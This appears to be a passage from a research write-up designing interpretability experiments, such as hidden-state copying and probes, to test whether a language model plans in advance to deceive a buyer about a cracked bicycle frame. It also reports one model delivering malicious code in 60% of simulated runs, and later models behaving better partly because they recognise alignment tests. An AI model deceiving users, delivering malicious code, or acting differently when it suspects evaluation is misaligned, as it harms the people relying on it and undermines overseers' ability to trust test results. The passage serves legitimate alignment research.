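A probe that distinguished the two purposes might only be detecting the difference in instructions, so the researchers should also copy the hidden states for the whole opening from the misleading conversation into the honest one, then let the model continue. They could try this with two questions from the buyer. "Is the frame sound?" asks about the fault directly, while "Could my daughter race on it?" would require the model to hide the fault in a different way.

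In a third version, the instructions would wrongly say that the frame is sound, so the model would make the same false statement without meaning to mislead anyone.

| Test | Lie chosen only when the question comes | Planned false sentence | Goal of keeping the buyer unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the states, then ask about the frame | The answer stays honest | The model says the frame is sound | The model hides the crack |
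| Copy the states, then ask about racing | The answer stays honest | Little change | The model hides the danger |
| Compare the states before a lie and before an honest mistake | No difference due to the coming statement | Both contain the false sentence | Only the states before the lie contain the misleading purpose |

If copying the states had no effect, the model might still have a plan. It could reread the original instructions, much as Gemma 3 can go back to the first line of a couplet for its rhyme. The researchers would also need to copy states from an unrelated conversation, to check that any change was not just caused by disturbing the model.

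To test for backward planning, the researchers could let the model write its own opening. A model preparing to mislead the buyer might mention the tyres and brakes first to make the bicycle seem safe. The researchers could show new readers only that opening and find out whether they would ask about the frame. If fewer readers would ask after seeing the misleading version, the opening would have helped to prepare the deception. The researchers could then copy the hidden states from before the opening to test whether those states caused the difference.

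This design would show whether a model can prepare a deception when told to, but not whether it would choose to deceive. Researchers could replace the instruction with an incentive, such as a commission on the sale. The two versions would still have to differ somewhere in their text, because identical text produces identical hidden states.

The model might also behave honestly because it recognises the test. In AISI's 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never did. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the later Anthropic models were also much more aware that they might be in an alignment test.
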